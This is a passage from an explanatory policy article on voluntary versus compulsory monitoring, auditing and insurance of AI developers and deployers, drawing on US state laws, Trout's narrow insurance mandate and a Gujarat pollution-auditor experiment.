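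This is a better incentive than a certificate that protects everyone who holds it, but it does little to bring in outside monitors. A company can do the testing or review itself and keep the results private until the state sues. Every company also gets a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, whether or not it follows a standard. And since the law mostly bans intentional misuse, a bank whose agent accidentally misquotes fees has no reason to seek protection.

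Texas also has a separate programme for testing new AI systems. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* offers participants legal protection and limited market access without the usual licence. As with the exemptions proposed for driverless cars, this is most useful to companies whose products don't fit the existing rules, and those companies aren't necessarily the riskiest.

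Other states are at an earlier stage. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a study of independent verification, due by 1 November 2026. In May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom. The draft bill discussed at the Ohio hearing would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption, as California once planned.

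### The case for keeping it voluntary

Voluntary schemes can start sooner than compulsory ones. SB 813, which doesn't require any company to join, still took more than 18 months to become law, according to the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), while the companies in the White House accord set themselves deadlines within about two months of signing. Compulsory audits have had more trouble in California. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), lists several bills that would have required independent audits of AI. Some became law only after losing the requirement, the governor vetoed another, and others were still pending.

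Business groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked common standards and sufficient resources. They had an interest in opposing the bills, but the committee also concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and how. Volunteers could help develop those rules. If 50 banks let auditors try different tests on their agents, a regulator could learn which tests predict customers' complaints before requiring those tests of everyone.

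Anthropic made a similar argument about developers in 2024, when it wanted to try third-party testing before settling on legal standards. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory testing of the most powerful models and a power to block their release. The committee quotes both positions. Anthropic's change of mind shows that support for a voluntary trial can turn into support for a law, but it doesn't show whether banks or hospitals are ready for one.

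Voluntary standards can also become mandatory. Trout gives the example of airbags, which insurers promoted and then lobbied governments to require. But early certifiers can gain too much influence over later legal requirements. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favours voluntary certification because it is flexible, but warns legislators against deciding too early which rules should exist and who should certify.

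Compulsory reporting may also make companies less candid. A bank that must report every mistake has a reason to write less down or define mistakes narrowly, and Cruise left the most damaging fact out of crash reports it was required to file. No study has compared how candid AI deployers are under compulsory and voluntary reporting. Trout and colleagues want both compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database run by NIST. A bank would then have to report a large loss but could share a near miss without being blamed.

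### The case for making it compulsory

The main argument for making monitoring mandatory is that voluntary schemes can leave most of the risk unmonitored, as happened with the modest reward in the five-bank model. Better rewards can persuade some risky deployers to join, but a deployer with enough to hide will refuse almost any offer.

Members may also use a voluntary badge to argue that new laws are unnecessary, much as TRUSTe's founders hoped to avoid privacy regulation. If an AI scheme's members had few incidents, they could cite that record even if the only reason for it was that safer companies had joined. Legislators would then be using evidence from the safest companies to decide whether to regulate the rest.

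Some states have started to make oversight mandatory for developers. Illinois's SB 315, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed as enacted by August 2026, requires large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A draft federal bill would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Both measures cover developers, so neither would require a deployer, such as a bank with a customer-service agent, to accept an audit.

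A law covering deployers would need to define them tightly. New York's employers could decide for themselves that the hiring law didn't apply to them, and few published an audit. A regulator would also need a list of deployers, the money to inspect them and a penalty larger than the cost of complying. For a shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, full audits would probably cost more than the harm they prevented.

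### Trout's narrow insurance mandate

Governments can also require companies to buy insurance, and then let insurers do the monitoring. Trout supports this for developers of the most advanced models, but only under strict conditions. His employer sells AI insurance but didn't fund the research.

Insurance normally creates moral hazard, so requiring it makes companies safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh it. Trout thinks this is most likely where companies already have too little reason to be careful. A developer worth $10 billion, for example, can't pay for a $100 billion disaster, so it may ignore most of the possible damage. Developers are also racing for market share, and their founders may be overconfident. A premium would make them pay for part of the risk in advance.

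He contrasts two versions of the mandate:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many | None for threats such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
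| Permitted insurers | Almost any, including a company's own | Only insurers with high financial ratings, and none that insure only their parent company |

Trout expects the broad version to achieve little. Insurers would compete on price, wait for losses before learning much about the risk, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

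The narrow version might fail because nobody would sell the cover. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of it, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the maximum payout. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05–0.5%. At the higher rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make existing insurers provide joint cover if the developers don't form one. American nuclear power has both kinds of insurer.

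Either arrangement would probably create a single specialised insurer. This would help monitoring, because rivals couldn't poach customers the insurer had paid to make safer. But a monopoly could try to keep safety standards low if courts judged negligence by what the industry normally does. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

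He answers three objections. One is that insurers may be unable to price such new risks. He agrees that it will be hard, but notes that a government agency would face the same problem. Insurers could still charge more for larger operations and require particular safeguards before offering cover. Charging by size might discourage developers from expanding too fast, but it wouldn't reward a developer for being more careful than others of the same size. That incentive would have to come mostly from the required safeguards.

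Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout cites a study of American legal reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence, and adds that courts tend to award larger damages when the defendant is insured. Finally, private oversight might stop governments from building their own expertise. Trout replies that private oversight and government regulation can support each other, because the threat of regulation keeps private overseers strict, but he concedes that this question needs a separate paper.

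Trout's argument doesn't support compulsory insurance for ordinary deployers. He expects insurers to add the least value where accidents are small and customers can punish a company for a bad product by leaving. Many of the mistakes a bank's AI agent might make fit that description, at least when customers notice them.

### Compulsory audits with honest auditors

Mandatory monitoring can fail even when companies submit to it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must get an environmental audit every year, and the regulator can close those that don't. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

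Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. When independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same factories, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking the required samples at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

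The researchers randomly chose about half the factories for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

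Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some of them were auditing factories under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from hiring more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for those far above the limit. Voluntary schemes have the most trouble reaching firms like these.

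The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped, and argue that the parts depend on each other. Random re-checks, for example, would do less if factories could still replace a strict auditor. Honest auditing also didn't end evasion. About 30% of factories in both groups submitted no audit in the first year, and some claimed the rule didn't apply to them.

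New AI laws mostly keep the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. In Illinois, developers hire their own auditors. California's final law lets verification organisations take money from the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. A bank could still choose a lenient organisation or replace a strict one the following year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's policy proposals include government or pooled funding for evaluators, which is closer to Gujarat's central fund. Brundage and colleagues want an official body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. For a bank's AI agent, a second auditor could do the equivalent of a re-check by testing a random sample of the same conversations without warning.
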